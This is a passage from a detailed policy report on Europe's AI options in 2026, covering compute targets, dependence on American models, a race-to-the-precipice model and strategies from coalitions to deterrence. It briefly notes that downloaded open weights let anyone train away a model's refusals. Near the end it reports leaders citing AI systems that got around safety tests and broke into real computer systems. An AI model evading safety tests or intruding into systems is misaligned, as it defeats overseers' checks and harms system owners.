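Snabe wants Europe's share of the world's AI computing power to reach 15 percent by 2030. Europe would have to more than triple its capacity to get there, because other countries are building too. If the world's capacity doubles every year, it will grow 16-fold between late 2026 and late 2030. Europe would then need 48 times what it has now, which means multiplying its capacity by about 2.6 every year.

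The tripling of data centre capacity planned under the Cloud and AI Development Act would probably fall far short of that, even though a data centre of a given size can hold faster chips each year.

### Money, people and adoption

Start-ups in the EU attract 6 percent of the world's venture funding for AI, according to Negele and colleagues. Venture funding is money that investors put into young companies in return for shares. It leaves out what Google, Meta and Microsoft spend from their own profits, so the 6 percent figure understates the American lead. One large deal can noticeably change the European figure. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026, more than half of what private investors put into AI in the EU in 2023. The deal valued Mistral at over €21 billion, 商傳媒 reports.

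Studies of the AI researchers Europe loses to American companies usually track people who publish at leading conferences. They miss the engineers who build data centres and products, and they have become less reliable as the big companies publish less. A study that records only the country where people work would also not count a researcher who moves from Paris to DeepMind in London as a loss to Europe, although she would then work for an American group.

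The gap looks smaller in AI use. Negele and colleagues call European adoption "a mixed story" and say it is probably somewhat behind American adoption. The Commission's figure that 13.5 percent of EU businesses use AI comes from a survey. Such surveys mostly record whether a company uses AI at all, so they are a poor measure of what European companies gain from it. A factory that runs on AI and an office with one chatbot subscription both count once, and employees who use a chatbot without telling their employer may not count at all.

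### ASML and Europe's other strengths

Europe is strongest in chipmaking machines. ASML has a monopoly on extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light of a very short wavelength to print the finest patterns on a chip, so the American lead in computing power depends on a European supplier.

The EU was also the United States' biggest trading partner in 2024, with trade worth $976 billion, compared with $840 billion for Mexico and $582 billion for China. In theory the EU could use its market and ASML's machines to negotiate for access to frontier models and chips. Negele and colleagues doubt this would be easy, because threatening to withhold either might provoke a political crisis, and because governments may become less willing to share AI as it grows more powerful.

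Snabe sees another strength in European industry. As AI moves into factories, hospitals and vehicles, developers will need engineering knowledge, good industrial data and places to test their systems, and Europe has all of these. China has them too, and it installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, about 59 percent of the world total, according to 凤凰网. The industrial AI agent made by Siemens, the German engineering company whose supervisory board Snabe chairs, has spread fastest in China. Europe starts from a better position in industrial AI than in chatbots, but China would be a very strong competitor.

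### Dependence on American models: the case of cybersecurity

A company that uses an American model over the internet depends on the developer's decisions about who may use it and for what. In one of Artificial Analysis' cybersecurity tests, for example, a model must reproduce a real weakness in open-source software and then repair it. Large 4 scores 82 percent, the highest of any model. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra score near zero because they refuse the task.

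They refuse because an attacker could make the same request. This is a reasonable precaution, but a hospital's security team may need this help, and it has no say in what an American company allows. Mistral presents cybersecurity as one of Large 4's main uses and offers a version with fewer restrictions to partners it has vetted. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mistral is selling the model to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI.

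The result is weak evidence of which model is the most skilled, since the strongest ones did not try. A company that runs Large 4, a European model, on its own servers will almost certainly still depend on American chips. Publishing the weights also creates a security risk. As Maier points out, anyone who downloads them can train away the model's refusals, and Mistral has already seen some misuse of the version it runs itself.

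If the best American models can find weaknesses that Large 4 misses, a defender who relies on Large 4 will leave some of them open. The Expert Forum on Frontier AI, a group of over 100 specialists that the AI Office first convened in April 2026, said that weaker models in general are "an imperfect substitute" for frontier ones. The group advised improving access to foreign models as well as building European ones, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026).

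### The RAND Europe study

*Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* is the fullest assessment of Europe's position and the source of several of these figures. The research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations published it in December 2025, and Negele and colleagues reposted it as a preprint in May 2026. The preprint differs only in its formatting and its lack of an executive summary, so it adds no newer evidence.

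The team reviewed about 300 articles, reports and papers between July and November 2025. They asked how soon AGI might arrive, how it would affect the balance of power, and whether Europe was ready. They judged readiness by how well governments understand frontier AI, how strong Europe's position is in the AI supply chain, and how coherent and well funded its policies are.

Europe did poorly on each count. It has no leading AI companies, so its officials often depend on outsiders to tell them what the technology can do. Britain has built expertise in its AI Security Institute, but Germany takes no part in some of the main international forums on AI safety. The EU's programmes are spread across many Commission departments and national governments, while defence and intelligence remain national matters. The EU must also reach a consensus before it can respond to a crisis.

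This was a narrative review, so the team chose the literature they considered most relevant, without a fixed procedure for selecting and weighing it. They read only English-language work, an odd limitation for a study of European governments. Daan Juijn, one of the two lead authors, had helped design the Centre for Future Generations' €30–35 billion laboratory. A different team could have chosen other figures, though these limitations don't make the review's figures wrong.

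The study recommends an AGI Preparedness Report rather than the laboratory. The Commission President would order the report, modelled on Mario Draghi's report on competitiveness. Someone with great political authority and technical credibility would lead the work, finish it within months and present it to Europe's heads of government. The report would set out which AI capabilities Europe can buy from partners and which it must control itself, how to prepare for job losses and new security threats, and what kind of international rules Europe should seek.

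Recommending another report may look like a way to postpone the decision. The team reasonably argues that mistakes in either direction would be serious, since Europe could invest too early in the wrong things or fail to secure access to something essential. But governments still have to agree on the money for much of what followed Draghi's report, even though it was widely admired.

### When AGI might arrive

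The urgency of the problem depends on when AGI arrives. Negele and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. They consider it plausible that AGI will emerge between 2030 and 2040, "or even earlier", but present this as one scenario and not a precise forecast. They compared expert surveys and forecasting models, then looked for anything that would stop the growth of compute, data or algorithmic efficiency, and found no sign of a sharp slowdown before 2030.

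By November 2026, forecasters expected AGI much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The group gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is a higher standard than the RAND study's, so AGI as RAND defines it would arrive at the same time or sooner.

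The RAND team stopped collecting evidence in November 2025 and drew on a wide range of forecasts. The AI Futures Project had an extra year of evidence, but it relied heavily on an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at one company. A group that follows the leading companies so closely may notice an acceleration early or mistake a temporary one for a lasting trend. European governments would be unwise to plan as if either forecast were certain.

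Europe's medium-sized gigafactories are unlikely to open before autumn 2028, and its target of 15 percent of world computing power is for 2030. If the RAND study's timetable is right, Europe could achieve both before AGI. If the AI Futures Project's is right, AI could already outperform top experts when the first of these gigafactories opens, and Europe would need to have secured access to models developed by others by then.

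### Warnings with a deadline

In 2026 several groups gave Europe a date by which it had to act.

| Warning | Published | Time left | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Forum on Frontier AI | July 2026 | One to two years | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |
| *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* | September 2026 | One year | September 2027 |
| Snabe's blueprint | 30 November 2026 | 12 to 18 months | Late 2027 to mid-2028 |

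The members of the Expert Forum came from European AI developers, other companies, investors, universities, think tanks and governments. They warned that "the next one to two years could be decisive". They said AI had gone from struggling with basic tasks to reaching the limits of existing tests in about three years, and that Europe lacked the computing power and late-stage investment to keep up. They wanted governments first to make Europe more attractive to private investors, with computing power and energy as the most urgent priorities.

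This evidence shows that AI is moving quickly and that Europe is behind, but not why two years would be enough or why three would be too late. Developers and investors stand to gain from the measures the forum proposed, although that does not make the measures bad. The AI Office published the findings but did not adopt them as the Commission's position.

In June, Michiel Bakker of MIT, who co-wrote the RAND study, and his colleagues presented their warning as a scenario called *Europe 2031*. A scenario can help politicians imagine how one problem might lead to another, but it cannot show how likely those events are or when they will happen.

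In September a coalition that included the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager said that Europe had a year to act. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*, reports that the coalition also wanted Europe to have 15 percent of the world's AI computing power by 2030. According to *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), no company, government or EU institution paid for or directed the work. Industry experts could comment on drafts but had no vote or veto. The coalition was therefore more independent of industry than the Expert Forum. Members of the coalition did not have to agree with everything in the strategy.

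Snabe's blueprint has attracted the most attention. The Commission appointed him as an unpaid adviser until 31 March 2027. He suspended his roles at Google Cloud and the American software company C3.ai for that period, according to the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*. Euronews' *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026) reported that his appointment still raised questions about conflicts of interest. Siemens would obviously benefit from a European push for industrial AI.

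He was due to deliver a full report in March 2027 but presented initial recommendations four months early because AI was advancing so fast. He proposes ten initiatives, each with a goal for 2030 and steps to complete within 12 months (EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026)). Six concern sectors such as health, transport and defence. The other four cover AI models, governance, computing power and semiconductors, according to The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026). The proposals include a European company to design chips.

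Europe has 12 to 18 months to create "momentum and direction" so that it can compete to lead in the responsible use of industrial AI, according to Snabe's blueprint, as quoted in B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026). This is a narrower claim than Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) suggests. Snabe accepts that Europe is far behind in developing AI. In September he had already told the commissioners to use AI to raise productivity and not to chase American and Chinese models, according to Stanciuc's *EU’s AI envoy tells commissioners to focus on using AI* (2026).

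The blueprint presents the 12 to 18 months as an estimate, and Snabe justifies the urgency by how fast AI is advancing. The deadline is more believable for building computing power than for adopting AI. Chips, power connections and building permits take years, so a government that wants more computing power by 2030 has to start soon. A hospital or factory that starts using AI in 2029 instead of 2027 will lose two years of benefits, but it can probably buy a better and cheaper system by then.

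Past experience gives some reason to think that newcomers will still be able to reach the AI frontier. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year, but no model since has led for much more than three months. Chinese companies have stayed within 14 months of the leaders throughout. If newcomers can still catch up, Europe would lose money and influence by starting late, but it would not be shut out permanently.

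The deadlines would matter much more if AI began to do most of the research that improves AI. The company with the best model could then improve it faster than anyone else, and a six-month gap might keep growing. The AI Futures Project expects this to happen, and on its forecast even late 2027 could be too late to begin. Nobody has shown that the leaders' advantage will keep growing in this way, but a government that waited for proof would have very little time left to respond.

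The similar dates should not count as separate confirmations, because the September strategy and Snabe's blueprint share the target of 15 percent, and all these groups were looking at the same rapid progress and the same small European share of computing power. Fifteen percent is close to the EU's share of the world economy, which makes it a natural figure for politicians to choose, but that does not show how much computing power Europe needs.

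The blueprint is not binding, and the public can comment on it until 22 January 2027. The Commission plans to assess progress in March, when about four of Snabe's 12 to 18 months will have passed.

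## Whether Europe should join the race: competing strategies and their risks

More spending on AI would make Europe a stronger competitor, but it might also make the race more dangerous. A developer that fears losing to a rival has a reason to skip safety work that slows it down. European governments therefore have to consider how their entry would affect the way American and Chinese developers behave, as well as what Europe would gain.

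### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a small mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

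A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, so when µ is large, a team gains little by cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n if there are n teams, and then the cut only makes a disaster more likely. This costs ε/n. The teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing only its own choice, when the gain equals the cost:

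se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

With two bitter rivals (e = 1) and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 1/2 and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Adding a third team lowers every team's safety level to 1/3 and raises the risk to 67 percent. Enmity affects the risk just as much as the number of teams. If the two rivals were half as hostile (e = 0.5), both would take full precautions and the risk would be zero.

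The results change when teams know more. If each knows only its own capability, the weak teams cut the most corners. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on how far ahead it is of the team in second place. The formulas give these risks of disaster when e = 0.5:

| What the teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, three teams | µ = 4, two teams | µ = 4, three teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
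| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 63% | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 12% | 17% |

Adding a third team usually makes the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal (µ above about 2.7). In that case only weak teams take risks, and three teams are less likely than two to all be weak. Armstrong and colleagues think that splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and that it is better to encourage teams to merge.

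AI companies publish test scores for most of their models but keep some models private, so the race in 2026 is probably closest to the bottom row, where an extra team always adds risk. But the model of the race assumes that every team is equally likely to be the most capable, which is plainly wrong for Europe. If everyone knew that a European developer would stay in third place, the leader would have no reason to change its behaviour, because its closest rival would still be the team in second. The European developer would add to the danger only if it got close to the lead, which is its supporters' goal.

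The model also leaves out most of Europe's reasons for entering. It has one race with one winner, and a loser cares only about who won and whether there was a disaster. In practice, several companies release similar AI systems within months of each other, and a country without its own systems may have to accept whatever terms those companies set. Teams in the model also cannot discover an easier way to make AI safe and share it with the others, which would be one of the main purposes of a public laboratory.

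### Building a European frontier developer

In June 2026 European users abruptly lost access to two American models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone until the government lifted the order, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Access had already been unequal. In April Anthropic gave Mythos, which is unusually good at hacking, first to selected American partners so that they could prepare their defences. The EU's cybersecurity agency obtained a promise of access only after months of negotiation, according to Nič's *Evropa a špičková AI* (2026).

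The Record reports that the EU is drawing up criteria for who in Europe should get such models, and contingency measures in case a company or foreign government cuts off access. A European developer would offer more protection because Washington could not order it to exclude Europeans, though Washington might still restrict the chips. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI Initiative*, a proposal to pool resources for frontier AI, also lists data theft and poor terms of trade among the risks of depending on American or Chinese suppliers.

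A European model could also improve Europe's bargaining position without being the best. Suppose the leading American model is worth 100 to a hospital and a European one is worth 60. The American company could charge up to 100 if the hospital had no alternative, but only up to 40 more than the European model's price if it did. If the European model were worth only 20, the American company could charge up to 80 more than its price, so the gain in bargaining power shrinks as Europe falls behind.

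The main objection to joining the race is cost. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* estimates that a serious attempt to catch up would cost about €800 billion in the first three years, Nič reports. That is about 25 times the budget of the Centre for Future Generations' laboratory. The paper calls a half-hearted attempt "probably the worst of all possible paths", since Europe would spend heavily and still depend on others. Customers also spend a hundred times as much in total on American frontier models as on those of Europe's "fast follower", so a developer that stayed slightly behind could not expect sales to cover its costs.

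Supporters can reply that the laboratory was never meant to match the leaders at everything. Some members of the Expert Forum on Frontier AI wanted Europe to back a few risky projects where it might take the lead, including alternatives to today's methods, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*. This is a sensible way to spend tens of billions, but it would not have helped a European company that lost access to Mythos in June unless one of the projects had already succeeded.

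Others think Europe is in the wrong race. The Polish Institute of International Affairs argues in *A Br(AI)ghter Future for the EU* (2026) that the EU's 2025 programmes largely copy the American approach with much less money. In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, Caudron argues that Europe should aim for the most useful models and the best use of them, rather than race for the most powerful ones. He also argues that no superpower could use AI to dominate the others without bringing down the world order. That may be true of an all-out attack, but the world order survived when the United States cut off access to two models in June, so Europe would still need protection against smaller kinds of pressure.

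A group of entrepreneurs and scientists drew the opposite conclusion in October. Their open letter to European leaders, The54's *Europe Cannot Sleep Through the AI Revolution* (2026), calls for flagship institutions and a strategy "to compete and win". The signatories warn that anything left out of the EU's 2028–2034 budget will not exist before 2035. The budget deadline is a good reason to decide soon, but many of the signatories run technology companies that would benefit from the money.

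### Specialising with other middle powers

Brookings recommends that Europe, Japan, South Korea and other middle powers stop trying to match the United States and China in every part of AI. They would pool what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing power and test sites, while each country would control how it uses the results. The aim is to have enough alternatives that no single supplier can dictate terms.

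A coalition would concentrate on AI for factories, machines and infrastructure, where American companies are less entrenched than in chatbots. China already leads in robotics, with about two million industrial robots in use, 4.5 times as many as Japan, so the coalition would lose a contest on price or volume. It could do better in hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and defence, where regulators and insurers may refuse a Chinese control system however cheap it is.

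Japan has already started with its Noetra project, which has investment from 44 companies and organisations and is developing models for robots and industry. South Korea would contribute memory chips and its own AI models. Epoch AI listed eight South Korean models as notable in 2025, four times as many as European ones. Europe would contribute money, a large market and big industrial customers. Rival manufacturers could train shared models without handing over their data, because each could run part of the training inside its own plant.

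Public purchasing is the most original part of the plan. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works each year. Reserving 1 percent of that for suppliers in the coalition would give them €20 billion a year in orders, twice the total public money planned for the gigafactories. Companies could borrow against guaranteed orders, as Airbus did, and governments would not need a new EU tax or joint debt. World trade rules limit this kind of preference, so governments would have to rely on security exceptions.

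Public orders would not cover the full cost. Brookings estimates that a credible effort would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national programmes could supply only tens of billions. It also acknowledges that an American export rule could stop Noetra's project, because the planned cluster needs about 27,500 NVIDIA chips.

Washington might do that. In June 2026 the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI. In August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to tell governments they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose demands conflict with American ones. The immediate target was a new Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a coalition of American allies. The department has not confirmed whether it sent the letter.

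Brookings replies that the dependence is mutual, since American companies need Dutch lithography machines, Japanese materials and Korean memory. It advises the coalition not to threaten to withhold them, because this would provoke the confrontation the coalition wants to avoid. That is prudent, but it relies on Washington noticing what it could lose without being told. Specialising also leaves a gap, because a hospital with an excellent European control system would still need a frontier model to defend it against attackers who had one.

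### Joining an American-led project

Europe could instead seek a vote inside the leading project. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the organisation that the United States and its partners created in 1964 to run communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would ban outside training runs of more than 10²⁷ operations unless the project approved them.

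That limit is 50 times what Mistral used for Large 4, and a large gigafactory at full size would need about 290 days to reach it. Europe could therefore mostly continue with its current plans, but it could not make a serious attempt to catch up with the leaders.

Forethought mainly wants to slow development at the most dangerous moment. With no competitors close behind, the project could pause for a few months to make its AI safe. In the race model, this amounts to merging the teams. The plan is also meant to stop any one country from controlling a superintelligence. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, every founder's leadership would have access to switches that shut down the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model.

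European governments would have much less control over ordinary decisions. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, so it could make these decisions alone. The other eight founders would share 15 percent. If they split it equally, Germany and the Netherlands would together have less than 4 percent. The EU could join only as a non-founding member.

Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. If the EU bought all of the 23 percent open to later members, then the EU, Germany and the Netherlands would together hold about 27 percent, less than the third needed to block a decision. Any four founders could also block a decision by withholding their consent, so Germany and the Netherlands would need two other founders to join them. This founders' veto is a real safeguard, but France could not take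 part in it.

Washington has no obvious reason to accept even these limits. Forethought expects cost-sharing, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips to appeal to the United States. If these incentives failed, the other founders could threaten to withhold lithography machines, close their markets or build an "Airbus for AGI". Forethought thinks even weak threats might be enough, because the United States would give up so little. But if the threats are weak and the concessions small, Europe is unlikely to get more than a minority shareholder's influence.

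Forethought has itself become less sure of the idea. It now thinks that AI improving its own software may cause a smaller leap than it once expected, and that companies may solve more of the safety problem for commercial reasons. Both would weaken the case for a monopoly, which also risks bad decisions and concentrated power.

### Rules and inspection first

Some campaigners for AI safety regard a CERN for AI as a distraction. They expect a new European laboratory to be two or three generations behind the leaders, so its work would not stop anyone else from building something dangerous. They think the world lacks enforcement and political will more than research. They want governments to agree on red lines, meaning AI capabilities or uses that no developer may pursue, and then create an inspectorate like the IAEA to check compliance.

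Proposals to agree on general commitments first and settle the details later follow the example of earlier treaties. Countries agreed on a general convention to protect the ozone layer in 1985. Two years later, they set limits on particular chemicals in the Montreal Protocol, which they tightened as scientific evidence improved. The EU likewise passed the AI Act before it had settled every technical detail.

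The race model gives this strategy some support. Three bitter rivals with µ = 1 each choose a safety level of 1/3. If inspectors could hold all three to 0.9, each would still have a one-in-three chance of winning, but the risk of disaster would fall from 67 to 10 percent. Every team would be better off, but without inspections each would choose a lower safety level.

Inspectors might also do harm if they reveal too much. In the model, teams that know each other's capabilities usually take more risks than teams that know nothing. An inspectorate could avoid this by confirming that a company meets the standard without publishing how advanced its unreleased models are. The IAEA already keeps commercial secrets, though news of an AI breakthrough would be harder to keep quiet than the design of a fuel plant.

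Brookings makes the sharpest criticism of regulation without independent capability, calling it "dependence management". Supporters of regulation can reply that large American technology companies have changed their behaviour to keep access to the European market, as Brookings acknowledges, and that Europe can begin regulating now, while any laboratory would take years. Still, the hospital in the earlier example could more easily do without the American model if it had a decent alternative. A modest European developer and a strict regulator might therefore help each other, provided they were separate.

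Politics is a greater obstacle. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and won support from Sam Altman and Elon Musk. A spokesman for Germany's digital minister responded that stopping AI development in Europe was not viable, according to trend.at's *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* (2026). A halt in Europe alone would achieve little, because the leading developers are elsewhere. The campaigners want limits that bind everyone, which Europe cannot impose by itself.

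### Deterrence and an open coalition

A more confrontational strategy assumes that no nuclear power would let a rival build AI capable of overwhelming it. Threatened states would first spy on the project and then sabotage it, an arrangement known as mutual assured AI malfunction. Some strategists want France, Britain and the EU to organise this in advance and use it to bring about cooperation.

One proposal is to start with a small coalition that any country could join, perhaps the Benelux states or Europe's largest economies. Members would use their combined position in the supply chain to negotiate for access to AI. Eventually an international body would gather most of the world's advanced chips at a few monitored sites and develop AI there. Member states could shut a site down remotely if about 30 percent of them agreed, so six countries in a coalition of 20 could stop a project the other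 14 supported.

European governments would try to persuade the United States and China to join by warning them that certain steps, such as automating AI research outside a cooperative framework, threaten everyone's security. Their response to such steps would escalate from trade restrictions to cyberattacks and sabotage, with missile strikes on data centres as a last resort. France and Britain would also strengthen their nuclear forces so that nobody could use AI to disarm them.

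Supporters point out that European states have moved quickly before. In May 1950, France proposed pooling coal and steel. Six governments signed the treaty 11 months later, and the new institutions were working by August 1952. Supporters also argue that threatened countries will issue such warnings sooner or later, and that an early one leaves time to negotiate.

The comparison with coal and steel has a serious flaw, because the six founders joined without any threat of missiles. France and Britain would be threatening the United States, an ally that supplies Europe's AI chips and that much of Europe relies on for defence. Washington would probably not believe a threat that would be disastrous for Europe to carry out. If it did, it might hide its data centres or attack first. In the race model, such threats would raise enmity, which always increases the risk.

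Supporters answer that a strike would come only after every milder measure had failed, and that each warning would come with an offer to cooperate. This makes a sudden war less likely, but a government that had already taken most of these steps would find it hard to stop without losing credibility. The coalition does not need the threats, because countries could bargain together, share computing power and keep membership open to the United States and China without planning military strikes.

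### What the September 2026 strategy recommends

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* is the most detailed attempt to choose among these options. It covers AI that changes the economy, science and geopolitics much faster than any earlier technology, and its recommendations assume that such AI arrives by the end of the decade. It treats guaranteed access to frontier models as essential. It discusses building them in Europe but concentrates on securing access to foreign ones "because of the extremely high costs" of a successful European project.

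European countries would obtain access by offering AI companies the building sites they badly need. France, Scandinavia, Spain and Portugal have cheap electricity, and Germany and Poland have old industrial sites with gigawatt-scale grid connections. Under the proposed "compute for access" bargain, as Nič explains it, a host country would provide a site and a fast permit, and the company would guarantee European customers the same access to its models as its customers at home, including early access to restricted models such as Mythos. A company that broke the contract could lose its favourable electricity supply or, in an extreme case, its chips.

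The bargain would go far beyond current plans. According to trend.at, Monika Schnitzer, who chairs Germany's council of economic experts and convened the group, says Europe needs an additional 45 gigawatts of power for data centres by 2030, at a cost of about €1.3 trillion. At that price, the €30 billion gigafactory programme would pay for about one gigawatt. Schnitzer says European companies cannot raise such sums alone, so the EU must attract more foreign investment.

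According to Stanciuc, the experts also want an alliance of willing member states to use Europe's strengths in the supply chain, above all ASML's machines, to apply pressure. This is their clearest disagreement with Brookings, which would not do so. Negele and colleagues judge that Europe has only limited leverage in the AI supply chain, so the alliance would have to choose its demands carefully.

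Competition economist Cristina Caffarra attacks this whole line of thinking in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026). She argues that Europe would give American companies permits, cheap energy and tax breaks, and end up more dependent on them. One of her main targets is Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who was among the strategy's research leads.

The June cut-off supports her argument. Anthropic excluded Europeans because its government ordered it to, and a contract with a company cannot bind the US government. Europe could punish the company by cutting off its electricity, but that would not restore access to the model, because Europe would not have the weights needed to run it. The contract would work better as a deterrent. A company with tens of billions of euros at stake in Europe would lobby hard against another order, and an American president might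 listen. Europe would also keep the buildings and grid connections if the deal collapsed.

Schnitzer and Daniel Privitera, of the Berlin think tank KIRA Center, started the project, and the group wrote *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* between May and September 2026. Research leads drafted the text with support from other experts, and a council of 14 reviewed it. The strategy lists the economist Daron Acemoglu, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former Irish prime minister Leo Varadkar among the council's members. Privitera settled disagreements and took final responsibility. Some contributors used AI for research, fact-checking and early drafts, and reviewed its output.

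Michiel Bakker, who worked on both the RAND study and the *Europe 2031* scenario, was also on the council, so the three documents are not fully independent. The council chose not to cover military AI or how best to support AI adoption, although adoption is central to Caudron's alternative and defence is central to the last strategy above. Its conclusion that access is better than building is persuasive on cost, but it is less certain that anyone can guarantee access to a technology that governments increasingly treat as a matter of national security.

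### Whether one body could promote AI and police it

Most of these strategies would have European officials encourage AI in some way and make it safe. Governments might be tempted to give both jobs to one agency, and the IAEA appears to show that this can work. It has had both jobs for nuclear energy since 1957, and its inspectors have still reported governments that broke the rules.

But the IAEA sells no reactors, so it loses no income from a bad inspection report, and it can require inspections in return for help. Its safeguards inspectors also have a fairly narrow task. They check whether nuclear material has gone missing and do not decide whether a reactor is too dangerous to run.

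National regulators make that decision, and governments have concluded that the same body should not both promote and regulate nuclear energy. The United States broke up its Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, after years of complaints that it was too lenient towards the industry it promoted, and gave safety regulation to a separate agency. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which countries adopted at the IAEA in 1994, requires each member to keep its nuclear regulator effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy.

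Regulating AI looks more like overseeing reactor safety than counting plutonium, because the regulator has to judge whether a developer has done enough to prevent a disaster. The EU has made its AI Office responsible for both regulating AI and supporting its development, according to the European Commission's *What the EU does*. These roles conflict little when the support consists of running training courses or helping small companies test their products, but funding a frontier developer would create a serious conflict. If an agency had put €30 billion into a laboratory, its officials would be reluctant to recall the laboratory's best model, and every penalty on an American rival would look like protectionism.

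A European laboratory and a European inspectorate should therefore have separate leaders and budgets, even if one law creates both. They would compete for the same scarce experts, but they could share test equipment and train staff together, as long as the laboratory had no say in the inspectors' findings or careers. The inspectorate could still reward cooperation, for example with faster approval for developers that open their data centres to regular visits.

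## Autumn 2026: European leaders call for an international institution

In her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026, Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament that "we do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to get the most value from it. *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift, because a year earlier she had described European AI as essential to Europe's independence.

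Von der Leyen also wanted the leading developers to slow down. She promised to invite the main frontier laboratories to discuss how Europe could support their efforts to "pace the frontier" (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*, traces the phrase to an essay that Dario Amodei of Anthropic published on 12 September. Amodei urged rival laboratories to improve their models more slowly and to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. He also wanted an exemption from American antitrust law so that the companies could coordinate.

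Von der Leyen argued that if the people developing self-improving models think it is time to slow down, politicians should think so too. But the developers disagree. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta took the opposite view to Amodei, arguing that competition already gives laboratories a reason to build safely. Leading companies may also gain from a slowdown that holds back their rivals. Developers' warnings deserve attention, but they are a poor substitute for a public body's own assessment.

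### Whether the EU can slow anyone down

Von der Leyen gave no date for the meeting and named no companies. Members of the European Parliament gave her plan a mixed response, and sceptics noted that most leading developers are outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026).

Since August, the Commission's AI Office has been able to test a model and restrict its sale in the EU. But the AI Act doesn't limit how fast a company may train its next model in an American data centre.

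Competition law gives the Commission a more direct role. Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements between companies that limit technical development and restrict competition in Europe, unless they bring benefits that consumers share. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models, they might break this rule even if US antitrust law exempted them. The Commission could support a slowdown without the US government's consent by telling the companies in advance what kind of agreement it would accept.

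Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, told Soares and Jahangir that the speech was unusually direct about the dangers. But he thought Brussels still lacked clear red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and a plan for what to do if nobody can show that a system is under human control. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails after the Commission had worked with the industry to loosen digital rules.

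Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface questioned von der Leyen's idea that Europe can leave frontier development to others. She agreed that Europe need not win the race to build ever larger models, but said it needs enough technical expertise in models and hardware to keep its advantages in applying AI. Supervision also requires such expertise, because officials who have never worked with a frontier model may not know what to test.

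*State of the Union 2026*, the Commission's summary of the speech, lists the talks with laboratories and cooperation with like-minded countries on evaluation, verification and early warning. The biggest AI projects announced in the speech were for industry, and Jim Hagemann Snabe's blueprint followed in November.

### The Call for Control

Some of those like-minded countries were already preparing a joint appeal. On 17 September, The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten wants EU AI talks at UN* (2026) reported that Rob Jetten wanted a coalition of European countries to move faster on international rules. He also backed creating a Dutch AI safety institute.

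Four days later a group led by Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland posted online. The leaders pointed to AI systems that had recently got around safety tests and broken into real computer systems. They made three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols. These would include mandatory testing before release, and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.
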